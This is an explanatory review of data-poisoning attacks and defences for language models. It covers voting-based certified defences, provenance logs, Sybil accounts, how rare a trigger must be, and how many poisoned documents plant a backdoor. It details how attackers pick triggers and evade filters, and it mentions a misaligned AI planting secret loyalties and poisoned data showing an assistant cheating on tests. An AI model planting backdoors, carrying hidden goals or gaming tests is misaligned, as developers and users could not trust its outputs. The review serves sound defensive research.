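A cap limits how much poison each contributor can add, but it doesn't guarantee that the poison will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that does give a guarantee. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example can change only one classifier's vote.

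Levine and Feizi split the data by example. A developer who wanted to limit each contributor's influence could instead split it by account, so that everything from one account went to the same model. Someone who posted a million documents from a single account would still affect only one vote.

Suppose that 1,000 models choose between two answers, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the other. The number of bad contributors that can't change the result is at least

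$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the losing answer and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the vote is 620 to 380 and a tie would go to the losing answer, the formula gives 239 divided by 2, rounded down to 119. Each bad contributor can move one vote from the winner to the loser, so 119 of them can bring the result to 501 against 499. One more would make it 500 each.

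This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. Bad contributors can use common words, write perfect prose and know exactly how the system works, because the proof relies only on how many of them there are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison. The guarantee is only that the answer would have been the same without the bad contributors, so the answer may still be wrong.

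How much poisoned data the method can withstand depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the classification of at least half the test images would stay the same even if an attacker inserted more than 500 images into the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was nine. Harder tasks need more training data, so a developer can't split the data into as many parts without making each model much worse.

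If a model needs *n* examples to learn a task and the dataset has *N*, the developer can train about *N*/*n* models, and an attacker who controls half of them can always change the result of their vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, but further gains may be small. If the hypothesis in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

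The method is impractical for a large language model because it needs too much text and computing power. If 1,000 models of the same size split NIST's 11 trillion tokens between them, training would take about as much computing as it does for a single model, because each token would still pass through only one model. But each model would see only 11 billion tokens, far too few for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Making every model as good as the original would take 1,000 times as much text and computing power. Answering a question would also take 1,000 times as much computing, because every model has to vote.

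Voting is also harder for chatbots because good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. The models could vote on one token at a time, but a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways, which can split the vote. If the top two tokens got 300 and 280 votes, the guarantee would cover only nine bad contributors.

Voting would also lose rare knowledge. If only ten contributors have written about a subject, at most ten of the 1,000 models will have trained on their writing, and the other 990 can outvote them. This follows from the guarantee, which blocks honest contributors as well as dishonest ones. When the vote is 620 to 380, 119 contributors can't change the result, even to correct an error. The objection that rarity filters delete unusual knowledge therefore applies to voting too.

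The idea may be more practical for ratings. Many developers use them to train a separate model that predicts which replies people will like, then train the chatbot on its scores. They could split the ratings by account, train perhaps 20 such models, and use the median score to train a single chatbot. However, Levine and Feizi tested only image classifiers, so it isn't clear how much protection this would give.

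### Keeping records of where data came from

A developer can't limit contributors without provenance records, which show where each piece of training data came from, when it arrived and what happened to it afterwards. The developer can also use these records to investigate an attack later. If a model starts recommending quillamint for migraine, the developer can look up who supplied the quillamint articles and check everything else from the same accounts.

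Records can show that different-looking items have the same origin. In a 2020 case described by PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, software that locks people's files and demands payment. Many samples had reached a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar. All of them also had the same compile time, the moment at which the program was built, and this revealed a connection that exact matching of the files would have missed. Someone had used an automatic tool to make many variants of one original. Some of the variants didn't run, but they were still classified as the same family.

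Web records are usually less precise. They may identify the website but not who wrote a particular comment on it, so a limit on each site would treat a newspaper's journalists and its anonymous commenters as one contributor.

Identifying an attacker also doesn't undo the damage to models already trained on their data. Similarly, when a Claude user withdraws permission for training, Anthropic stops using their stored conversations in new training, but this doesn't remove them from models it has already trained. Removing a contributor's influence completely would normally mean retraining the model without their data.

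Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note published in January, proposes stricter records for a different kind of attacker. Its author worries that an employee, a foreign government or a misaligned AI system could give a powerful model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden goal of serving a particular person. If that model then did most of the company's research, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The note considers three levels of security:

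- Plan A: the company prevents anyone from secretly replacing a widely used model, tests trained models for hidden goals, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data.
- Plan B: the company does the same but without the record.
- Plan C: the company only tests the trained models.

The author suspects that leading AI companies are at Plan C, and expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run because an attacker could add poisoned data without leaving a trace. With Plan A, a company could filter the recorded data before training, or keep it and use it to guide tests of the finished model.

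The note doesn't specify how to make the record tamper-proof. One common method is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store the hashes in a log that no single employee can edit. Before training, a program checks that the files match the log. This would expose an insider who added documents after the filter had run, which word counting cannot do.

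A perfect record still doesn't identify harmful text. If a developer collects a poisoned page from the web in the normal way, the log will accurately record it as an approved page. Forethought therefore treats the record as an aid to filtering and testing. The author proposes experiments in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to stop it. The defenders would get more security measures whenever the attackers win. The author describes the note as rough and is less confident than usual in its conclusions. It contains no experimental results, so the case for Plan A currently rests on argument.

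### Fake accounts and honest newcomers

The most obvious way to get around a contributor limit is to open more accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If each account can add at most ten pages, one person with 30 accounts can still post all 300 copies of the quillamint article.

Replacing the cap with a gentler rule doesn't solve this. Suppose that an account's total influence grows with the square root of the number of pages it posts. One account with 300 pages then counts as about 17 pages. If the attacker spreads *n* pages evenly over *m* accounts, the total becomes

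$$m\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} = \sqrt{nm}$$

With 30 accounts this comes to about 95 pages, and with 300 accounts it comes to the full 300. Any rule that counts an account's later pages for less than its first gives an attacker a reason to spread pages across more accounts, and a rule that counts every page equally isn't a limit.

The strength of a contributor limit depends on how hard it is to get another account. Companies can ask for a phone number or a payment, and look for accounts that share a device or become active at the same time. None of this would stop a large group of real people, like the users who attacked Tay, or an attacker who takes over existing accounts. Running many accounts has also become easier. Weeks and Cheruvu (2023) studied an attack in which automated agents chat with a public chatbot, so that it picks up toxic language when its developer next trains it on users' conversations.

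Limits still make an attack harder, even when the poison is well written. An attacker can use a language model to make poison read naturally with little effort, but must still pass verification 20 times to get 20 verified accounts. A small attack may need few accounts, though. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker, an ordinary contributor to a shared dataset, used only 50 examples, which five accounts could supply under a cap of ten examples each.

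Among honest people, the filter harms newcomers most, because it judges users by their record and newcomers have sent few messages. Suppose an honest person's labels disagree with the model's 10% of the time, and the filter removes anyone whose labels disagree at least 30% of the time. After 30 messages, it would wrongly remove about 0.2% of honest users. After ten messages it would remove 7%, and after three messages 27%, since a single disagreement would be enough. Ju and colleagues saw some of this harm in practice. When all their users were honest, the user filter raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 6%.

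Sending more messages won't help people who have good reason to disagree with the majority. If most users label a phrase as offensive, but speakers of the dialect it comes from know it isn't, those speakers will keep disagreeing with a model trained mainly on everyone else's labels. The filter would classify them as trolls, with more confidence the more they contributed. A plain cap is fairer in this respect because it applies equally to everyone, whether or not others agree with them. But it wastes more good text because it also limits the most reliable contributors. For example, a limit of ten pages per website would keep only ten articles from an encyclopedia.

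A developer could reduce the harm to newcomers by holding back their contributions until their accounts had some history, then counting those contributions in full. Companies train their models in rounds, so an honest newcomer might miss only the next round. An attacker could wait too, but would have to keep every fake account behaving normally in the meantime.

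## Does a hidden trigger have to be rare?

If every backdoor needed a rare trigger, a developer could disable all of them by deleting rare strings from the training corpus while keeping the rest of each document. If common words also work as triggers, deleting rare strings stops only the attackers who use rare triggers.

"Rare" has to mean rare in clean text, because the poison itself adds copies of the trigger. One trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) is a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary writing. At the highest dose, the researchers put it in about 500,000 documents, so a filter that counted strings in the poisoned corpus would have classed it as fairly common. A developer would have to compare the corpus with one known to be clean to see that the string was unusual.

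Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) point out in *BFClass* that many older text classifiers already filter out rare words by replacing them with a single placeholder meaning "unknown word", which would erase a rare trigger and probably wouldn't reduce accuracy. Deleting rare words is safer, though, because the placeholder can itself become the trigger. This happened when Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) used misspelled words as triggers in *BadNL*, and the models learned to link the placeholder with the attacker's label.

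### Why early attacks used rare words

One reason is that clean text seldom contradicts a rare trigger. Suppose that an attacker puts a word in *n* training examples that all have the attacker's label. The word also appears in *c* clean examples, and a share *p* of those have the same label. Among all the examples containing the word, the label's share is

$$\frac{n + pc}{n + c}$$

Suppose 100 poisoned reviews contain the trigger word and carry the attacker's label, and half of the clean reviews containing the word also carry that label. If the word appears in 10 clean reviews, 95% of all the reviews containing it have the attacker's label. If it appears in 1,000, only 55% do, so the word barely predicts the label and the model has less to learn from it. Kurita and colleagues worried that fine-tuning would overwrite a common trigger, which is the same problem at a later stage.

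The other reason to use a rare trigger is that it seldom fires by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which studies triggers in a chatbot's own replies, still lists rarity in everyday conversation as a requirement. In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the rare word "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) appeared in about 42 of every million exchanges.

Some attackers, however, rely on innocent users to set off the backdoor by accident. Raghuram and colleagues note that a short trigger made of common words suits this purpose better. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) adds that rare words make poison easier to detect because they change a sentence's meaning so much, and that later attacks combined several common words for this reason.

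### Tests on small classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested trigger words of many frequencies on three sets of reviews. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most settings, and rarer words worked slightly better. The difference was larger when the trigger was a verb tense. Replacing a very unusual tense with the present perfect cut success by about 10% in a dataset of film reviews, 44% of which already contained the present perfect. The same replacement cut success by only 0.5% in another dataset, where 5.3% of reviews contained that tense.

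These results may understate the effect of frequency. By default, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training example, so half the data was poisoned. If they kept that default when they varied the trigger word, almost any word would have worked.

Li and colleagues instead measured how much poison each trigger word needed for a 90% success rate. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and found that the amount rose almost in a straight line with the word's frequency. The minimum was roughly

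$$\varepsilon = 0.092\,\rho + 0.15$$

where *ε* is the percentage of the training set that is poisoned and *ρ* is the percentage of reviews that contain the word. In a training set of 42,500 reviews, a word that never appears in clean text needs at least 64 poisoned examples. A word that appears in 10% of reviews needs at least 455, about seven times as many.

Common triggers are therefore harder for an attacker to use, but perhaps less so than one would expect. Those 455 poisoned reviews would be mixed with 4,250 clean ones containing the same word, so only about 55% of the reviews with that word would have the attacker's label. The model can probably learn the trigger anyway because other words explain the labels of the clean reviews. The association test from He and colleagues caught common triggers when 20% of the data was poisoned, but this trigger would score only about 7, far below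 their cut-off of roughly 18.

Li and colleagues built a defence on their finding. For each training example, a language model trained to spot substituted words picks the word that looks most out of place. The program then counts how often each word was picked in examples with the same label. It flags a word if the count exceeds the minimum that an attacker would need for a word of that frequency, so the threshold is higher for common words. This found every trigger in their tests, all of them words of medium frequency, and the full method removed more than 95% of the poisoned examples. This is a good reason to adjust thresholds to frequency instead of deleting rare words. But the method needs labels, and it only looks for single words that don't fit their surroundings.

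Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, came closer to isolating the effect of frequency. They added a short sentence about a "strong actor" to 5% of a set of film reviews and labelled those reviews negative. Then they repeated the attack with three synonyms that were less common in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of positive reviews that each trigger made a model label as negative.

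| Model | "strong" (1,681 uses) | "powerful" (980) | "capable" (433) | "vigorous" (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0 | 21 | 70 | 97 |
| Logistic regression | 33 | 42 | 91 | 100 |
| LSTM | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rarity mattered a lot for the two simple statistical classifiers at the top. It mattered somewhat for the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and made no difference for BERT and RoBERTa, which are closest to today's language models. Those last two rows of 100s are weak evidence that rarity doesn't matter, though, because with 5% poison the rates were already at 100% and a rarer word couldn't raise them. With 1% poison and the word "powerful", BERT still scored 100% but RoBERTa scored zero, so a test at about that level might have shown an effect. The published rates also look like fractions of 33, which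 suggests that each is based on only about 33 test reviews.

Raghuram and colleagues also compared a few single-word triggers. They added a trigger to 5% of the positive film reviews used to fine-tune FLAN-T5 and left the labels correct. "Seriously" then made the model call 94% of negative reviews positive, compared with 71% for "Honestly" and 85% for "Xylophone", which didn't occur in the clean data. Three words are too few to establish a pattern, but "Xylophone" had no advantage from being rare.

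### An ordinary-looking trigger in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares a rare trigger with an ordinary-looking one in language models trained from scratch on web text. The rare trigger was a fixed string of unusual characters, and the ordinary-looking one was any file path that contained a certain company's name. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three rounds of clean training then turned each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

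The researchers ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. In their main measure, a prompt counts as a success if the planted behaviour appears in at least one of the 32 tries. They chose this measure because an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker might need only one success. It can make a weak backdoor look strong, however. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

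$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

which is 48% when *p* is only 2%. The table therefore gives single-try rates as well. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary-looking, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries | Ordinary-looking, single try | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
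| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 50.9 | 1.8 |

At the largest size, even the worst run with the ordinary-looking trigger did far better than the best run with the rare string. At the smallest size, the two triggers' ranges overlap. The rare string also seems to have worked on only a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per try, about 44% would have succeeded at least once, but only 10.5% did.

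These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poison. With the other kind, the largest model's rates were 3.2% for the ordinary-looking trigger and zero for the rare string.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can work without a strange string that a filter could look for. It's weaker evidence that common triggers work better than rare ones, because the two triggers differed in more than frequency. The rare string was fixed and meaningless, while the file paths varied but shared a meaningful name, and the models learned the general pattern. After the first round of clean training, the largest model responded to new paths about as often as to paths from the poisoned data (92.0% and 92.2%).

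The test prompts differed too. The file paths appeared in users' own requests to set up software, while the rare string appeared in extra material, such as a chat message, attached to an unrelated task. The researchers kept installation tasks out of the rare-string set. The planted behaviour may have suited setup requests better, so some of the 92.7% could be due to the kind of request rather than the trigger. Without the trigger, the rare-string prompts produced the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of tries, but the researchers didn't report a similar test for the setup requests.

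To check whether the extra material was lowering the rare string's success rate, they inserted the string at a random point in the task itself. The largest model's success rate was then 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%. The middle model's was 4.8% and the smallest's 1.3%, also close to their original rates, so the string's position made little difference. But the check used the same tasks, so it doesn't show how well the string would have worked in a setup request.

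Some smaller experiments suggest the gap between the triggers depends on the set-up. In a single run on 40 billion tokens with 0.025% poison, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, five times its average in the main experiment. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the smallest model, neither trigger worked on more than 0.1% of prompts.

A trigger can look ordinary and still be rare. A file path, for example, can be very rare as a whole even if it consists of familiar words. The researchers made up the file paths and didn't report how often similar paths occur in web text.

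### Length may matter more than rarity

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues compared nine trigger phrases. They fine-tuned a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for each phrase and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared with and without the phrase. The best phrases were long and read like instructions. For these, the behaviour appeared 94–95% of the time when the phrase was present and 0–18% when it was absent.

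Short medical phrases were much worse triggers. When the phrase was absent, the planted behaviour still appeared 28–29% of the time, nearly as often as in a model that had learned it with no trigger (32%). These phrases are rare in general text, so rarity alone didn't stop the backdoor from activating when the trigger was absent.

Lai and colleagues conclude that length appeared to matter more than rarity, and they leave the reason to future work. Their comparison doesn't isolate length, just as the file-path experiment doesn't isolate frequency. The long phrases were instructions, while the short ones were fragments of medical notes. Lai and colleagues had also chosen all nine phrases partly because they were uncommon in general text. A long phrase is usually rarer than its parts, so length can be hard to separate from rarity.

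A common trigger can also help a backdoor spread. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoors generally passed from teacher to student more successfully when the trigger words were more frequent in the distillation text. Kurita and colleagues' worry about overwriting applies to training on clean text written by people, which weakens the link between a common trigger and the planted behaviour. In distillation, a teacher with a backdoor may repeat that link in its own output.

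### Common words in rare combinations

A trigger can be rare even if every word in it is common. Suppose that three words each appear in 1% of a billion documents, independently of one another. Each word appears in ten million documents, but all three appear together in only about 1,000. A filter that counts single words would not flag any of them.

Triggers that combine common words work, at least on small models. Raghuram and colleagues tested a phrase made of three ordinary English words, and inserting only one of the words had almost no effect. Early attackers chose rare words because clean text seldom contradicts them and users seldom type them by accident, and a combination of common words can have both advantages.

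A developer could count combinations instead of words, but there are too many combinations for rarity to be a useful signal. The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* use a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion ordered triples. A corpus of 100 billion tokens contains at most 100 billion triples of adjacent tokens, so at most about one in 35,000 possible triples can occur in it. Almost every page contains some new triples, so a rule that removed documents with rare triples would remove almost everything.

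Words that needn't be neighbours are harder still. A page with 500 different words contains 20.7 million sets of three.

A filtering program could ignore any combination of words that occurs only a few times, because a backdoor needs repetition. Counting neighbouring words is also practical on a large scale, since Franz and Brants counted word sequences as well as single words in 2006. But ordinary phrases recur too, and in unlabelled text the developer has no obvious way to tell them from triggers.

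For labelled data, Raghuram and colleagues suggest shortlisting perhaps 100 words that are much more frequent under one label than under the others. The defender then runs a flip test like Kurita and colleagues' on these words, alone or in pairs and triples. A list of 100 words gives 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the model has to process many examples for each. This may be practical for a small classifier, but it would be very slow for a large language model. The method also works only if every word of the trigger is skewed enough towards one label to make the shortlist.

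### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether rarity itself matters, researchers would have to repeat the same attack and vary only how often the trigger occurs in clean text. They could invent a string and add harmless documents containing it to the clean part of the corpus, for instance none in one run, 1,000 in the next and 100,000 in another, while keeping the string, the poison and the test prompts the same. Yavuz and Gursoy ran a similar experiment, but they changed the word itself, and the sentence around it may have been distinctive enough to serve as a trigger whichever adjective they used.

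The poison rate would have to be low enough that the attack sometimes failed, or the result would be another row of 100s. The researchers would also need to measure accidental firing, try several different strings and train more than one model at each frequency. (In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, three runs of the same experiment on the middle-sized model gave anything from 24% to 84%.)

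This experiment looks affordable for a well-funded laboratory. Pretraining the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 3.7 days on eight GPUs, so testing one string at five frequencies, with three runs each, would take about 444 GPU-days, plus the later training. If Li and colleagues' straight line also holds for pretraining, the attack should weaken as the number of harmless copies increases, and deleting rare strings would at least force attackers to plant more poison. If the success rate hardly changes with frequency, an attacker could switch to a common trigger and the attack would work almost as well.

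## How many poisoned documents are enough, and can a threshold catch them?

Whether a trigger is rare or common, an attacker has to plant enough poisoned documents for the model to learn it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* explains that researchers used to assume the attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Earlier pretraining experiments poisoned 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe because their corpora are so big. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

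Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 such documents were enough. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and is the source of the 250-document figure in earlier sections. If the number stays about the same as models grow, the poison becomes a shrinking share of the corpus, which affects what a filter has to do.

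### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of a fixed amount of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gave 24 combinations, each run three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

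Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up tag), then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the tag appeared in its input. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

With 100 documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poison's share of the largest corpus was

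$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus, a share about 22 times as large, but the attack worked no better on that model. According to Anthropic, the smallest model ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the two largest reached 400 to 500.

This attack probably needs fewer than 250 poisoned documents, and may need far fewer. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, output after the trigger began to break down once the model had read about 100 to 125 of them. However, Souly and colleagues didn't train any models with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

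It is also unclear how far the result extends to today's largest models. NIST's example of a model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens is 40 times the size of the largest one tested, and 250 documents would supply only about one in 26 million of those tokens. The planted behaviour was about as simple as a backdoor can be. Halder and colleagues found that general damage to a model instead grows roughly as a power of the poison rate. The poison in the backdoor experiments was also so conspicuous that a filter for garbled text might well have caught it, but the researchers were measuring what happens once poison is in the corpus and didn't test any filters.

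### Changing the behaviour and the mixture

To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Because pretraining many more models would have been expensive, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how much clean text lay between them.

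The attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch, and the researchers suggest that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch teach it less than 50 spread over several. Someone posting on the web can't control the order of training, but a few hundred documents in a huge corpus would nearly always land in different batches.

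Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and a formula fitted to the results was

$$S = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

where *S* is the attack success rate as a fraction, *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the attacker's costs by about a tenth. The formula is only a rough fit. It can't give a success rate above 86%, yet one of the poisoned models complied with 96% of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

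They repeated the German experiment by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number needed hardly changes with the amount of clean data, though it can change a lot with other things, such as the training settings.

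Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analysed a model made of a single artificial neuron and asked how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must move an example away from normal ones, when the attacker controls only a small share *π* of one class of the data. If the model can only reweight features it already has, the strength must grow in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can learn a new feature for the trigger, as modern networks can, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker with a hundredth of the poison then needs a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times.

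This helps explain why poisoning a tiny share of the data can work, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. For a trigger of fixed strength, the theory still implies that poisoned examples must make up some minimum share of the data. It also assumes unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in it.

### Clean data can weaken a backdoor or strengthen it

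Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text after the poison sometimes removes the backdoor, even if clean text mixed in with the poison makes little difference. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

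Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%. The same kind of training brought Pythia's rate almost to zero. But a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples against it. The researchers also didn't put their gibberish models through realistic safety training, so they don't know whether those backdoors would survive it.

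Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists after being told to answer in German, though they contained no German words. Every request in this poisoned set came from a user called Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

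Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Even 20 times as much poison without any clean data produced at most 4% German.

The effect also appeared when the poison was not written by a model. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and was given an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Only 8.1% of the model's replies to Michael then sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the share to 71.9%.

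In a third experiment, replacing about four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones made the backdoor stronger. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the test. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's replies to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When only about 194 were poisoned, the figure was 15.7%.

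Clarke and colleagues think that the clean data provides a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the request for numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so the model has no reason to connect the German with the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same kind of request without the name, which leaves the name as the only thing that distinguishes the poison. In their simplified model, the fraction of the behaviour that the trained model picks up is

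$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With those values, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%.

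The experiments broadly support this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the German replies to zero. In the cheating experiment, though, one general instruction dataset still raised the misaligned replies from 6.7% to 9.7%, so a close match isn't always necessary.

A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute poison in a fine-tuning set. Testing a supplier's data by training a trial model on it alone is also risky, because the backdoor may appear only after the developer adds the rest of the data. A safer test would mix the suspect examples with clean ones of the same kind.

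Removing poison still helps. If a filter removed 90% of the 5,000 poisoned lists and none of the clean ones, the formula's result would fall from 76% to 25%. In the real experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the model began to learn the German backdoor only at about 500 poisoned examples.

These results may have little bearing on web-scale pretraining. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a small image classifier. When they diluted the poison so far that batches averaged less than one poisoned example, the effect weakened again. If a pretraining corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, nearly every batch would have none.

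### Harder behaviours can need far more poison

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, at least in fine-tuning, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to add a hidden malicious action to its normal work. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more. The success rate showed no steady trend across poison rates. However, the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than Souly and colleagues' study, where it varied a hundredfold.

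Near the threshold, the attack's success also depended on chance. In four runs that differed only in their random seeds, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss was almost identical across the runs, so a developer could not have used it to tell where the attack had worked best.

At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from about 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. Both results come from training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to an existing model.

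The main contrary evidence on pretraining comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tried to plant a harder behaviour. The model had to run an attacker's command, and the backdoor had to survive three rounds of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not survive in any of five runs covering three model sizes. With 2,500, the most successful backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts after all the training, even though each prompt was tried 32 times.

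Document length explains part of the gap. The poisoned documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because they had about 500,000 poisoned tokens, but the attack still failed almost entirely.

Two of the other runs are hard to reconcile with a constant count. With 50,000 documents containing the rare string, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The extra clean text could explain the difference, but so could chance, because each model was trained only once and identical runs in the main experiment gave very different results.

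The table puts these thresholds together.

| Planted behaviour | Training | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 | 250 |
| Replies in German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | Not stated | 50 to 90 |
| Adapter backdoor (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) | Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters | Not stated | 15 or fewer |
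| Hidden malicious action (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Under 750 | Usually about 1,000 |
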